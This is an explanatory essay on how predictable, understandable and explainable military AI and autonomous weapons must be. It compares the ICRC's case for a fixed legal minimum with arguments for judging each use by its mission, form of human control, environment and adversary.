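# How predictable and understandable must a military AI system be? Why the answer depends on the mission, the human control, the adversary and the environment

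## What predictability and understandability mean for a weapon

Predictability and understandability are two qualities that governments, lawyers and engineers want from military artificial intelligence (AI). A predictable system does what people expect of it, and an understandable one does so for reasons that people can grasp. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from the widely shared view that both are vital and asks what level of each is appropriate in a given use. In 2026 governments meeting in Geneva worked on draft rules that would require an autonomous weapon's targeting functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, according to the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation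 that promotes the law of war. Hardly anyone objects to requiring predictability and reliability, but there is disagreement over what level is adequate.

Some people want one fixed minimum level of predictability and understandability for every use. Others would let commanders and their legal advisers decide what level is sufficient in each case. A third group would set several minimums, with higher ones for riskier uses. The three groups often misunderstand each other because the terms are poorly defined. In *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced the 2020 study, UNIDIR complained of "significant ambiguity" about what predictability and understandability are.

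### Autonomous weapons and targeting software

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without a human carrying out those steps. This definition closely follows the one that states provisionally agreed in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under that wording, a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand or if it destroys objects and kills nobody.

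The ICRC uses a similar definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) and describes how such a weapon works. A person switches the weapon on. Its sensors then measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radar returns, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile". The user therefore chooses a kind of target, a place and a time window, but not the particular object.

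A weapon can be autonomous without AI. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a mine detects its victim and explodes without further human action. A drone that steers itself but attacks only the target its pilot chose falls outside the definition. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) distinguish autonomy, a system's freedom in how it reaches its goals, from intelligence, its ability to work out the best way of reaching them. They add that machines gain autonomy when people decide to grant it, not simply by becoming more capable.

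AI decision support is software that helps people to decide, for example by proposing targets, and leaves the attack to them. The ICRC distinguishes it from autonomous weapons, but both can use the same components. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine an image recogniser that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. When it is used only for decision support, someone checks the footage, finds no weapon, and no attack follows. In an autonomous weapon, the same error can lead to a strike, perhaps out of radio range of anyone who could stop it.

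Three examples cover much of the range of military AI systems. The first is a warship's automatic gun. Its radar tracks approaching objects, and when one has the speed and course of an attacking missile, the gun fires within seconds. A sailor watches and can stop it. Navies have relied on such guns for decades. The second is a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area and then dives onto what it finds. Its crew has sent it, say, to look for armoured vehicles near a town where buses, tractors and lorries use the same roads. The third is software that sifts imagery and other intelligence and suggests targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass each one on. Israel's forces have used software of this kind in Gaza. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, notes that Israel has disclosed little about how the software works, beyond an assurance that AI does not select targets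 there without human involvement.

### Three senses of predictability

People who call a weapon predictable may mean any of three things, and a weapon can have one without the other two.

Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing or earlier use. Suppose the loitering munition identified armoured vehicles correctly in 95 of 100 trials, and does the same in 95 of 100 searches in the field. Its technical predictability is high, but its crew still cannot foresee what it will do in a given search, because they cannot tell which five will go wrong or whether the mistaken target will be a burnt-out lorry or a full bus. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a later UNIDIR study, calls such failures "known unknowns" because they are bound to happen but nobody can anticipate them individually.

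Operational predictability is how well people can foresee the system's particular actions in a real setting. Suppose the same munition is used after the first snow. Its engineers know that a cold, parked tank under snow gives off too little heat for the seeker, so they expect the munition to pass over the parked tanks and dive at the one that scouts have reported idling at a crossroads. It performs very differently than it did in trials, but the engineers can still foresee what it will do. They cannot foresee the consequences, because nobody outside knows whether a family is sheltering in the cellar of the corner house.

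Predictability of effects is how well people can foresee and bound the results of using the system, including harm to civilians. A navy might release experimental interceptor drones, with ten minutes of fuel, to hunt enemy surveillance drones over a stretch of sea it has cleared of ships and aircraft. Even if the drones behave unlike anything in their trials and no one can predict where each will go, the navy can still foresee that the worst result is some wasted drones.

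The ICRC argues that complex swarms whose behaviour emerges from machine learning would probably be unlawful in themselves, because a commander could know their behaviour only in terms of probabilities and so could not reasonably anticipate their effects. The example of the empty sea counts against such a general conclusion, but the legal test for a weapon covers all its normal or expected uses, and a swarm that is safe only over empty water may not stay there.

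The operational predictability of an autonomous weapon is inherently limited. A crew that already knew which vehicle it would hit, when and on which road could often use an ordinary guided missile. Users accept not knowing the details of a particular strike in return for speed or reach. Much of the legal effort therefore focuses on the weapon's effects. The GGE on LAWS text would forbid the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", and the measures it lists include limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. These limits make the effects easier to foresee by narrowing what can happen, without changing the software.

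People often confuse reliability with predictability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues (2022)* distinguishes them because a failure can itself be predictable. A gun that jams after every three hundredth round is unreliable, but its crew can predict the jams and plan around them.

### Who has to understand, and what

Understandability is how well a given person can grasp how a system works, what it can and cannot do, and why it did what it did. Wood and Rebera, drawing on Jenna Burrell, note that opacity depends on the user as well as the system. Software can be opaque in practice, because a person who might otherwise follow it lacks the training, faces too many connections to trace, or cannot finish reviewing a model before a retrained version replaces it. It can also be opaque in principle, even to its developers. Wood and Rebera consider virtually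 all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets opaque in both ways.

The engineer who builds the loitering munition needs to know which image features the recogniser relies on, and how the training pictures differ from what the munition will see in the country where it will fly. The commander who orders the launch needs different information. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a UNIDIR collection of fictional battle situations for legal exercises, suggests questions for that moment: what the system is for, what its limitations are, what data its makers trained it on, and which performance measures support the claims made about it.

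In *Predictability & understanding technology*, a podcast by the campaign group Article 36, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) propose that a weapon's user must be able to say, before launch, which external conditions will trigger force. The user does not have to read the code, just as the three of them could record a conversation online without knowing how the platform worked.

An operator who watches the munition in flight needs a more practical understanding, mainly a sense of when it is nearing its limits. Wood and Rebera compare this with the way a skilled handler knows an animal. After a strike on the wrong vehicle, an investigator also needs to understand the system. According to Spazian and colleagues, the investigator has to establish why the system behaved as it did and whether its users had reasonably anticipated the effects. That would be hard if the munition stored no record, even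 if its screen had been clear to the operator.

Explainability is the narrower capacity of a system, or of tools applied to it, to give reasons for a particular output. One common tool, which Marijan describes, is the surrogate model. Engineers fit a simple model that a person can read, such as a short decision tree, to the predictions of an opaque model. The tree imitates the opaque model's predictions without showing its inner workings. Marijan reports that some scholars think much of this research yields only an "ersatz understanding". Usage varies, and she also distinguishes interpretability, which concerns whether the people operating a system can follow its reasoning.

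The example of the analyst with the targeting software shows how explainability differs from understandability. The software might highlight the part of an image that weighed most in its suggestion, such as a long tube on the back of a truck. This explanation is useful if the analyst can check it, but it does not show that the training data contained no well-drilling trucks, which also carry long tubes. An analyst who knows about that gap but gets no highlighting may understand the software better than one who gets only the highlighting.

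### Predictable but opaque, transparent but unpredictable

People can often predict what a system will do without understanding how it works. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the human brain as an example. Scientists have barely begun to explain the brain, yet anyone can guess that a person will duck when a bat swings towards their eyes. The same can be true of a machine-learned tank recogniser. Minor and colleagues discuss one whose makers cannot say which characteristics of a tank it responds to, but its results on a test range might be steady enough for anyone to forecast.

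Such a forecast is limited because it rests only on past performance. If the recogniser in fact responds to the shadow a tank casts at midday, it will work only until evening, and no one will know to expect the failure. Minor and colleagues conclude that weapons that work this way might be unacceptable. Their reasoning is strongest where conditions change in untested ways, and weaker where conditions hardly change.

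A mine, by contrast, can be explained in a minute, but whoever lays it has no idea who will step on it, or in which year. The ICRC recounts that states first tried to control mines with fences, monitoring and limits on their working life, but in 1997 most of them banned mines that are triggered by a person. Even transparent software can surprise its users when it interacts with other software. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions, within a system or between autonomous systems, can set off unintended feedback loops.

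Understanding still helps with prediction. In the podcast, Richard Moyes calls it a building block, because a user who knows both what triggers the weapon and what is on the road can work out what is likely to happen. A user who lacks either piece of knowledge cannot, and with the mine, the user never knew what was on the road.

### The rules that a weapon's user has to meet

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds people and states, not machines. Four of its rules matter most here, and the ICRC explains how each applies to autonomous weapons.

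The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Tanks, warships and missiles are military objectives by their nature. A civilian vehicle that an army uses to carry troops is a military objective only while that use lasts, which is hard to capture in a stored target profile. The rule also forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as when a commander activates a weapon against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could well trigger it.

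Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Attackers must make this comparison before the attack. The ICRC argues that with an autonomous weapon they make it at activation, and that their judgment must hold for every strike that could follow, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.

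The rule on precautions in attack requires attackers to take all practicable steps to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. In the ICRC's reading, this rule may require an attacker to use another weapon if it would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce civilian harm.

The legal review of a new weapon takes place before it is used in battle. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to determine whether the weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers judge the weapon in its normal or expected use, so they must be able to anticipate how it will work. If further machine learning or another change alters the weapon's functioning or effects, it needs a new review.

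None of these rules gives a figure for predictability or understandability. They presuppose both, because no one can weigh the expected harm of an attack without some basis for predicting what it will do.

### Required and attained levels

The phrase "level of predictability" can refer to either of two things. The required level is how much predictability or understandability a use calls for, and the attained level is how much the system has in that use. A weapon is "not predictable enough" when its attained level is below the required level, and this can change from one day to the next even if the weapon stays the same.

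When the loitering munition searches open steppe where the only vehicles for miles are an armoured column, its crew can foresee fairly well what it will hit, and a mistake would probably only waste a munition. At the edge of the town, the required level of predictability and understandability rises because a mistake could kill civilians, while the attained level falls because more shapes resemble the target and there is more movement between launch and strike. The same happens, to a lesser degree, with the ship's gun when the ship leaves the open ocean for a strait full of fishing boats, with airliners overhead. Spazian and colleagues accordingly describe predictability and understandability as neither static nor universally measurable. The exercises by Persi Paoli and colleagues reflect this by giving each fictional situation variables, such as the presence of civilians or the quality of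 intelligence, in favourable, adverse and uncertain versions.

If a weapon is less predictable than its mission requires, users can make it more predictable by shrinking the search area or shortening the flight. They can also lower the required level of predictability by giving the weapon a job in which less can go wrong.

How predictable and understandable a military AI system must be depends on four features of its context. Mission criticality combines the value of success and the gravity of failure. The form of human control is when people act, whether by approving each attack, supervising with the power to stop the system, or setting limits before activation. The environment is the terrain, weather, traffic and civilian life around the system, which may or may not resemble its test conditions. The adversary is anyone who may try to jam, deceive or hide from the system, with varying skill.

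## The case for one fixed minimum

In May 2021 the ICRC asked governments for new binding rules, including a ban on any autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and limits on all others, such as keeping them away from civilians. Only the ban on unpredictable weapons sets a minimum for predictability and understandability. That ban has no exception for urgent or valuable missions, and it covers both the design and the use of a weapon. A weapon could therefore fall under the ban because nobody can foresee its effects anywhere, or because a particular crew cannot foresee them over a particular town.

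In a later legal analysis, the ICRC said that a user must know how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, and what effects the weapon could have in the circumstances, including the risks of error and enemy deception. The user should then be able to predict the effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". The ICRC compares this with ordinary guided bombs. A crew needs to know whether a bomb steers by satellite signals or by laser, because an enemy can fake the signals or block the laser with smoke. By that comparison, the minimum is fairly modest.

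In August 2026, just before the final session of the GGE on LAWS, the ICRC listed the parts of the draft text it wanted governments to keep. One was a ban on using weapons whose effects in attack the user cannot anticipate and limit. Another required predictability, reliability, traceability (the ability to follow an outcome back to the data and steps that led to it) and explainability in how the weapon operates. The ICRC says these provisions together put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. The 2021 proposal concerned a weapon's effects, but the 2026 paragraph also concerns how the weapon operates. This needs more justification, because a weapon can have predictable effects without being explainable.

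### The argument from indiscriminate attacks

The case starts from a rule that armies already accept, the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) explain in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, if the weapon cannot be directed at one, or if the attacker cannot limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. Gunners who shell a valley blindly break this rule even if every shell happens to hit a tank.

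An attacker needs some idea of what a weapon will do in order to direct it or limit its effects. The ICRC therefore likens using a weapon that the user cannot understand, predict or explain to "blind firing". For example, a commander might activate a weapon against military vehicles without knowing whether anything else in the area could trigger it. The ICRC considers the activation itself an indiscriminate attack, even if the weapon never hits a civilian vehicle.

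The ban on indiscriminate attacks also has no exception for important missions. Under the rule of proportionality, a more valuable target can justify more civilian harm, but a commander who cannot tell what a weapon will hit cannot justify the attack by the target's importance. Even governments that favour wide use of autonomy seem to accept this. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United Kingdom has argued that military necessity permits autonomous functions that serve a legitimate military purpose, but only where the law does not prohibit them on other grounds.

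If attackers must be able to direct their attacks and limit the effects, whatever the mission, then a weapon whose effects they cannot foresee fails in every context. The logic is sound, but it rules out a weapon everywhere only if nobody can foresee its effects in any setting, and few weapons are like that. The test is the same everywhere, but a weapon can pass it in one place and fail it in another. The experimental interceptors behave erratically, yet the navy can keep the harm they do within limits when it releases them over an empty sea. The same interceptors would fail the test over a harbour.

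Several of the 27 legal experts whom Bruun and colleagues brought together in Stockholm in 2022 similarly thought that the ban on using weapons indiscriminately matters more than the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. If they are right, a fixed minimum would mainly be a question commanders have to answer before each attack, and would only occasionally outlaw a whole type of weapon.

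The ICRC argues that a new treaty would be useful even if the minimum already follows from existing law, because states disagree about which limits that law sets and a written rule would settle some of those disagreements. It adds that bans have worked best when adopted before armies fielded the weapon, as with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. This historical argument is weaker for autonomous weapons than it was for lasers, since armies already use them. It still has some force for weapons that keep learning after launch and for complex swarms, which the ICRC identifies as likely to fall below the minimum.

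### Understanding as a condition of control

Campaigners reach much the same minimum by asking what it takes to control a weapon. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, proposes that users must sufficiently understand the weapon, including what would trigger it, sufficiently evaluate the place where they mean to use it, and limit the area and duration of its use enough to apply the law meaningfully. It also calls for a ban on any system that makes these duties impossible to fulfil. Without the ban, an army could buy a weapon that nobody can understand and then blame each crew for failing to understand it.

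The group attaches these duties to how people make decisions, because the same armed drone can take its targets from its operator in one attack and from a separate computer and sensors in the next. An inspector who examined only the aircraft could not tell which source was in use.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the GGE on LAWS in March that users' functional understanding is "a key component of meaningful human control", and that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without such control. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement from the same day, the coalition added that an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects depends on its predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It wanted wording on these qualities restored to the draft of the time.

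The link with responsibility is the more persuasive part of this argument. In the podcast by Minor and colleagues, Richard Moyes imagines an army that names an officer to "carry the can" for a weapon the officer does not understand. The officer is formally accountable, but it is hard to say what they did wrong morally, beyond accepting the job. Moyes would still hold manufacturers to account when a well-understood weapon malfunctions, as happens today with a faulty bomb. The objection is to making someone answer for effects they had no means of anticipating.

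Moyes borrows a test from European data protection law, which he describes as giving people subject to an automated decision the right to a meaningful explanation of it. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* draws on the same civilian precedent and concludes that a similar legal requirement for weapons would prohibit some kinds of system. The parallel is only partial, because a person killed by a munition cannot ask for the reasons afterwards and contest them, as someone refused a loan by a bank's software can. Moyes allows for this by requiring that users have their explanation before they launch. This is stricter than the civilian requirement because users must explain an event that has not yet happened.

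The argument from control has a gap. A critic could say that the navy in the interceptor example has plenty of control, however little it knows about the drones' software. Article 36 accepts that limits on time and area contribute to control, but it lists them separately from understanding, so it apparently does not think that tight limits can make up for ignorance. It gives no argument for this view. The practical difference may be small, because the weapons that armies most want to keep would be allowed under either view. Article 36 expects anti-missile guns to satisfy its rules comfortably, since their users know what makes them fire and control where and for how long they operate.

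### What "sufficiently" leaves open

A rule that depends on the word "sufficiently" does not seem to set a fixed level. Existing law does not set one either, and some of the experts whom Bruun and colleagues consulted thought the acceptable amount of unpredictability would often depend on the context. Experts and governments have suggested that users be "reasonably certain" or "sufficiently certain" of the effects, or have "sufficient assurance" of them. A crew could not work out from any of these phrases whether 95 correct identifications in 100 are enough, and neither the ICRC nor Article 36 proposes a figure.

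Article 36 has itself left open how the rule would apply to an opaque tank recogniser. In a 2021 podcast, the group suggested that such a system might be unacceptable, but three years later it said that evaluators would have to judge it against the agreed rule, knowing how the particular software works and what its outputs would mean in use. Two lawyers who both support the rule could therefore disagree about the same munition.

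The objection is right that the rule does not fix an amount, but the rule does fix a purpose. Users must understand and predict enough to direct the attack and limit its effects. Under this kind of minimum, the required level can rise with the harm that an error would cause, because it is reasonable to want more certainty before launching beside a school than over open steppe. But a vital mission, or an enemy that already has such weapons, does not justify lowering it, because neither fact shows whether the crew can foresee what their own weapons will do.

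The law of war already relies on rules of this kind. The proportionality rule forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a figure. Lawyers argue about borderline cases but agree that some attacks are plainly unlawful.

The minimum also excludes certain weapons. The experts in Stockholm broadly agreed that the law rules out a weapon that, as several of them put it, "targets everything that moves". But this is a poor example of a weapon too unpredictable or poorly understood to use, because it is easy to understand and, in one sense, perfectly predictable. It is unlawful because nobody can direct it at a military objective, so a ban on poorly understood weapons would add little in this case.

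A better example is a loitering munition that goes on learning in flight. Its crew launches it to hunt armoured vehicles, but in the second hour it detects lorries travelling among the tanks and begins to treat lorries as targets. Before launch, the crew could truthfully have said only that it would attack armoured vehicles and whatever else it came to class with them. Better training would not have improved that answer, because the new target profile did not exist yet. Over a road that civilians use, the crew cannot limit the munition's effects, however important the tanks are.

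Minor and colleagues consider a weapon that changes its target profile in use "straightforwardly unacceptable". The ICRC thinks that learning after activation can make a weapon indiscriminate by nature. Some of the Stockholm experts would prohibit weapons that learn in the field, however armies use them, while a few replied that learning could make a weapon more reliable if testing and legal review covered it beforehand. This reply works for some kinds of learning. If a munition adjusts its sensor to fog but cannot add a new type of target, its crew can still say what will trigger it. The crew of the lorry-hunting munition cannot, and testers could clear that weapon only by establishing in advance everything it might learn to attack.

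### Can an unexplainable process be discriminating?

The ICRC calls for effects that users can understand, predict and explain, and the argument from indiscriminate attacks supports prediction best. Attackers who can foresee a weapon's effects well enough to limit them seem to have done what the rule against such attacks requires, even if no one can explain the software. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, published William Boothby's *AI, the Box, and the Black* in 2026. Boothby, a retired air commodore and former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks there whether an AI process with an unexplainable outcome can count as discriminating at all.

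Boothby considers what tests can prove, without answering yes or no. A system may perform acceptably in every trial but for the wrong reasons, and the same logic may later produce a disastrous result. The tank recogniser that depends on midday shadows would be an example. An explanation is therefore useful as evidence of how a system would behave in untested conditions. Boothby adds that linking several AI systems may make the whole unexplainable even if each part can be explained. On this view, the rule should include the word "explained" because explaining a system helps people predict what it will do.

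Boothby also considers the reply that people make mistakes too. He answers that others can identify, understand and learn from a person's errors, but may not find out in time, or ever, what went wrong in an AI process. This is a good reason to want explainable weapons, though it is more about preventing the next mistake than about whether the first attack was indiscriminate.

He expects governments to treat trust as a matter of degree and set different thresholds for different uses, perhaps requiring complete confidence for a decision to use a nuclear weapon. That is closer to a graded minimum than to the ICRC's single rule. But he also thinks any use of force would probably require a high or very high level of trustworthiness, which comes close to a general minimum. He notes that commanders traditionally assume the weapons issued to them are lawful. If so, someone has to apply a minimum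 before the weapons reach them, because a junior officer cannot audit a weapon's software.

Boothby doubts that a strict rule would hold in a war for national survival, because a threatened state can be expected to pursue any technology that promises a significant advantage. The ICRC similarly concedes that anti-personnel mines survive partly because military powers will not give them up before their potential enemies do. This makes a minimum harder to enforce but does not change the legal argument.

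Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, makes a more direct case for explanation in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). Commanders are legally expected to make an honest and reasonable judgement on the facts. A commander who does not know why software has marked a building as a target cannot properly verify it, and may not notice when the reason for attacking it no longer holds. Sullivan's argument is most convincing for software that suggests targets, because a person still has to judge the suggestion before anyone fires. The user of an autonomous weapon makes a judgement when activating it, and at that point most needs to know what could trigger a strike.

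Sullivan acknowledges a widespread belief that the better an AI model performs, the harder it is to explain. If that is true, a fixed minimum of explainability could rule out the more accurate system. Suppose an opaque seeker picks the wrong vehicle once in 100 trials and a transparent one does so five times. A rule requiring the transparent seeker could lead to more civilian deaths, and the ban on indiscriminate attacks would not obviously justify that rule. Sullivan replies that opaque models may not perform better, and that people cannot judge their outputs by the human standards on which the law relies. Supporters of a minimum could add that the opaque seeker's error rate was measured in trials and may not hold in the next town. This objection deserves more weight the more that town differs from the trial conditions.

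## The case for judging each use on its own

The choice between an accurate but opaque seeker and a transparent one that errs more often depends partly on how closely the next town resembles the trial conditions, so someone has to assess the town before choosing. Supporters of case-by-case judgement apply the same reasoning to predictability and understandability in general. They argue that commanders and their legal advisers know the mission, the crew and the ground, so holding them to the existing law of war is enough, without a new threshold.

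### What the right level depends on

In 2020, Holland Michel asked what level of predictability and understandability is appropriate "in any given instance of use", assuming that the answer can change from one use to the next. Spazian and colleagues, who summarised the study a year later, attribute the variation partly to factors outside the system, including its operators and environment. Engineers therefore cannot measure a system's understandability once and print the figure in the manual, as they can with a missile's weight.

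Holland Michel's own example, which the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood quotes, is a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. Even if the drone works just as it did in testing and hardly ever fails, the people who send it in cannot know exactly what it will do, because they do not know what is in the tunnels.

The required level varies as well as the attained level. Drawing on UNIDIR's tabletop exercises, Spazian and colleagues list what should inform the type and level of human control in an operation: the system's technical characteristics, the doctrine and rules of engagement that go with it, the operation, the environment, the target, the adversary, the law, and the military advantage or disadvantage of using autonomous functions in that operation. They add that human control works only if the system is suitably understandable and predictable, so the same factors presumably affect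 how understandable and predictable it must be. Supporters of a fixed minimum would object to including military advantage, since they do not accept that it can lower the required level.

Holland Michel is open to standards. His five proposals are to agree on common terms, look at civilian work on the same problem, study the factors that determine appropriate levels, develop standard metrics for predictability and understandability, and assess whether training and testing can give people a robust understanding of AI and allow for its unpredictability. A shared metric does not require a shared threshold. Two armies could rate a loitering munition on the same scale and still demand a higher score beside a town than over open steppe. Without a common scale, a lawyer has very little basis for checking a commander's claim that a weapon is "predictable enough". In 2021 Spazian and colleagues still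 described such metrics as an open technical challenge.

### Reliable for whom, and at what task

Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that calling a weapon reliable is useful only if we name a task and a user. He is answering critics who say that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate because they cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians.

He starts with a rifle and a simple measure of its reliability, how often it jams. Soldiers can expect more jams in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and more still in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can change the jam rate within an hour. Some specialised weapons do worse than others on average but better in the one environment they were designed for.

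Reliability also depends on the user. People cannot rely on a system when they cannot predict what it will do, and some people predict better than others. A dog's owner can foresee behaviour that surprises a stranger, and an engineer can do the same with a complicated machine. Users can also make the system itself more reliable, as a trained marine does by clearing sand from a rifle's breech. The reliability of an autonomous weapon depends partly on the technicians who maintain it, arm it and counter enemy jamming, and no laboratory test measures how good they will be. Wood concludes that test results should guide commanders on when and where to use a weapon, but cannot support a single verdict on the weapon for all situations.

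One of Wood's examples is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view. Most such missiles cannot tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter, so if a commander fires one where both are operating, it may destroy the civilian one. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the people who used the missile there. By contrast, he thinks a commander could arguably send a fully autonomous system to clear an enemy trench unsupervised, provided that it operates only inside the trench and only for a short time. Gunners who shell a trench don't make new judgements between shells either.

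This argument refutes the case for a ban based on a single test score, but the ICRC's minimum already accounts for the user and the place. A crew that fires an anti-radiation missile into a mixed area fails both the ICRC's test and Wood's. The two sides still disagree about whether any weapon is so unpredictable that no crew should have it.

Wood's argument also creates a difficulty for his own side, which favours case-by-case judgement. That approach relies on lawyers who review weapons before armies field them. If reliability depends on the user, lawyers who clear a weapon before anyone has trained with it have to make assumptions about the crew that will use it.

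Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, applies similar reasoning to trust. He draws on Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use "trust" for both performance (whether something is capable and reliable) and morality (whether it is sincere and ethical). A drone that holds its fire near civilians may strike less reliably but still be the more ethical weapon. Wood imagines a highly lethal drone that is trusted by a regular army fighting an equally strong enemy but distrusted by peacekeepers. He suggests that the mission makes the difference. But the drone may be equally predictable to both forces. The peacekeepers distrust it because it is wrong for their job, which does not show that the army could accept a less predictable drone.

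### When an explanation is little help

The ICRC and the US Department of Defense both treat explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) thinks they overrate it, at least for the people who use weapons in battle.

Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, typically including the ship's gun and anti-tank munitions that respond to sound or vibration. Crews need to know when such a weapon will work, but they can learn this in training without becoming engineers. Other weapons may contain opaque AI that is unlikely to pick a wrong target. Wood's example is the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest linked to the US defence research agency DARPA, in which AI pilots reliably outperformed people in several aspects of close-range air combat. People may not be able to explain every manoeuvre, but he thinks targeting mistakes are much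 less likely in a dogfight. This assumes that someone has correctly identified the other aircraft as hostile before the fight starts.

The harder cases are opaque systems that could easily hit the wrong thing. If such a weapon operates without supervision, nobody can read its explanations during the mission. Before launch, the software could only list the factors that might matter, such as angles of approach, temperature and light. Wood expects that list to be too long to use or too short to represent the conditions the weapon will meet.

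When someone does supervise the weapon, an explanation can mislead them. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image recogniser examined a picture of a dog. One heat map marked the parts that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky, and an almost identical one marked the evidence for a transverse flute. An operator who saw only the husky map might have found it reassuring. Fuller explanations take longer to read, and a crew in combat may have only seconds. Wood also worries that officers will treat explainability as a formality and give a system to people who trained on a different one.

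Wood would rather have users work with AI systems as handlers work with military dogs. A handler doesn't know what a dog is thinking but has learned from long training together when it will obey and when it may not. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog. A stranger given written descriptions of them would do badly, because "faster and more frantic" means little to someone who has never seen the dog sniff normally. An animal psychologist might explain dogs better than the handler but predict this one less well. Wood wants dedicated handlers to train with a system from its development onwards, and he thinks it reasonable to hold them responsible for mistakes.

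This gives him an answer to the tunnel drone case. Nobody knows exactly what a soldier will do in an unmapped tunnel either. The test should be whether the handler can say what the drone will do if it meets a blocked passage or a person. That is better than requiring the handler to foresee every action, and supporters of a fixed minimum could adopt it too.

Wood's main historical case is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser. In 1988 its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. He attributes the disaster to poor cooperation between people, units and machines, and thinks better communication would have prevented it, whether or not anyone could explain the ship's combat system. The case supports his doubts about explainability. But according to an account he quotes, overconfidence in the system and a poor interface were to blame. Both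 are failures of understandability in the broader sense, because the crew did not grasp what they could and could not learn from their equipment.

Wood's argument is limited by three assumptions: that armies act in good faith, that they set their systems to miss targets rather than hit the wrong ones, and that the systems do not learn after activation. The fixed minimum exists largely for cases where one of these assumptions fails. His approach would also require many handlers. He wants one for each system or small linked group, yet he mentions an American plan to use thousands of new autonomous systems within two years. Engineers can also change a weapon's software overnight, after which the handler's familiarity with the old version may be a hazard. Explanations would help here, and Wood agrees that they are valuable to the engineers who design these systems and investigate their failures.

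### Harm that goes to plan

In panel remarks at the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent in October 2024, the researcher S. Kate Conroy questioned the emphasis on predictability (Conroy, 2024, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*). She said that decision-makers and organisations would probably judge what is "predictable enough" subjectively, according to their military objectives. She added, "Focusing on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes." She reasoned that people had meticulously planned some of the most shocking AI-enabled harm to civilians in current wars, using limited AI that did exactly what they asked.

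According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, early in the 2026 war with Iran the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its data labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. If that account is right, even perfectly predictable software would have suggested the same building as a target.

Conroy's examples show that predictability is not enough to protect civilians, but it still matters, because an unpredictable weapon would add accidental harm to the deliberate kind. The examples also raise a doubt about case-by-case judgement. If the worst harm comes from what commanders decide to do, there is reason to doubt whether they should also decide how good their weapons need to be. Conroy herself wants to leave less to the commander's discretion, starting with stronger legal reviews of new weapons, which she considers the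 easiest step. She considers the hardest to be heavy investment in up-to-date information about the civilians around a target, so that decision-makers understand where they are using force.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States has made flexible judgement its official policy. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software and for realistic trials, which together should provide "sufficient confidence" in the weapon. The department also says the weapon must have demonstrated appropriate reliability under realistic conditions.

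The choice of "appropriate" was deliberate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 government white paper that calls it "a flexible term" because no single level of human judgement fits every case. This flexibility is sensible because a sailor who had to study and approve every shot from the ship's gun would be too slow to stop an incoming missile, while the same requirement might be reasonable for a loitering munition near a town.

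The directive regulates human judgement, not predictability as such, but users who cannot foresee what a weapon might do have little basis for judgement. Its scope is also narrower than the ICRC's. It leaves out mines and systems that are not weapons, which would seem to exclude software that suggests targets to an analyst.

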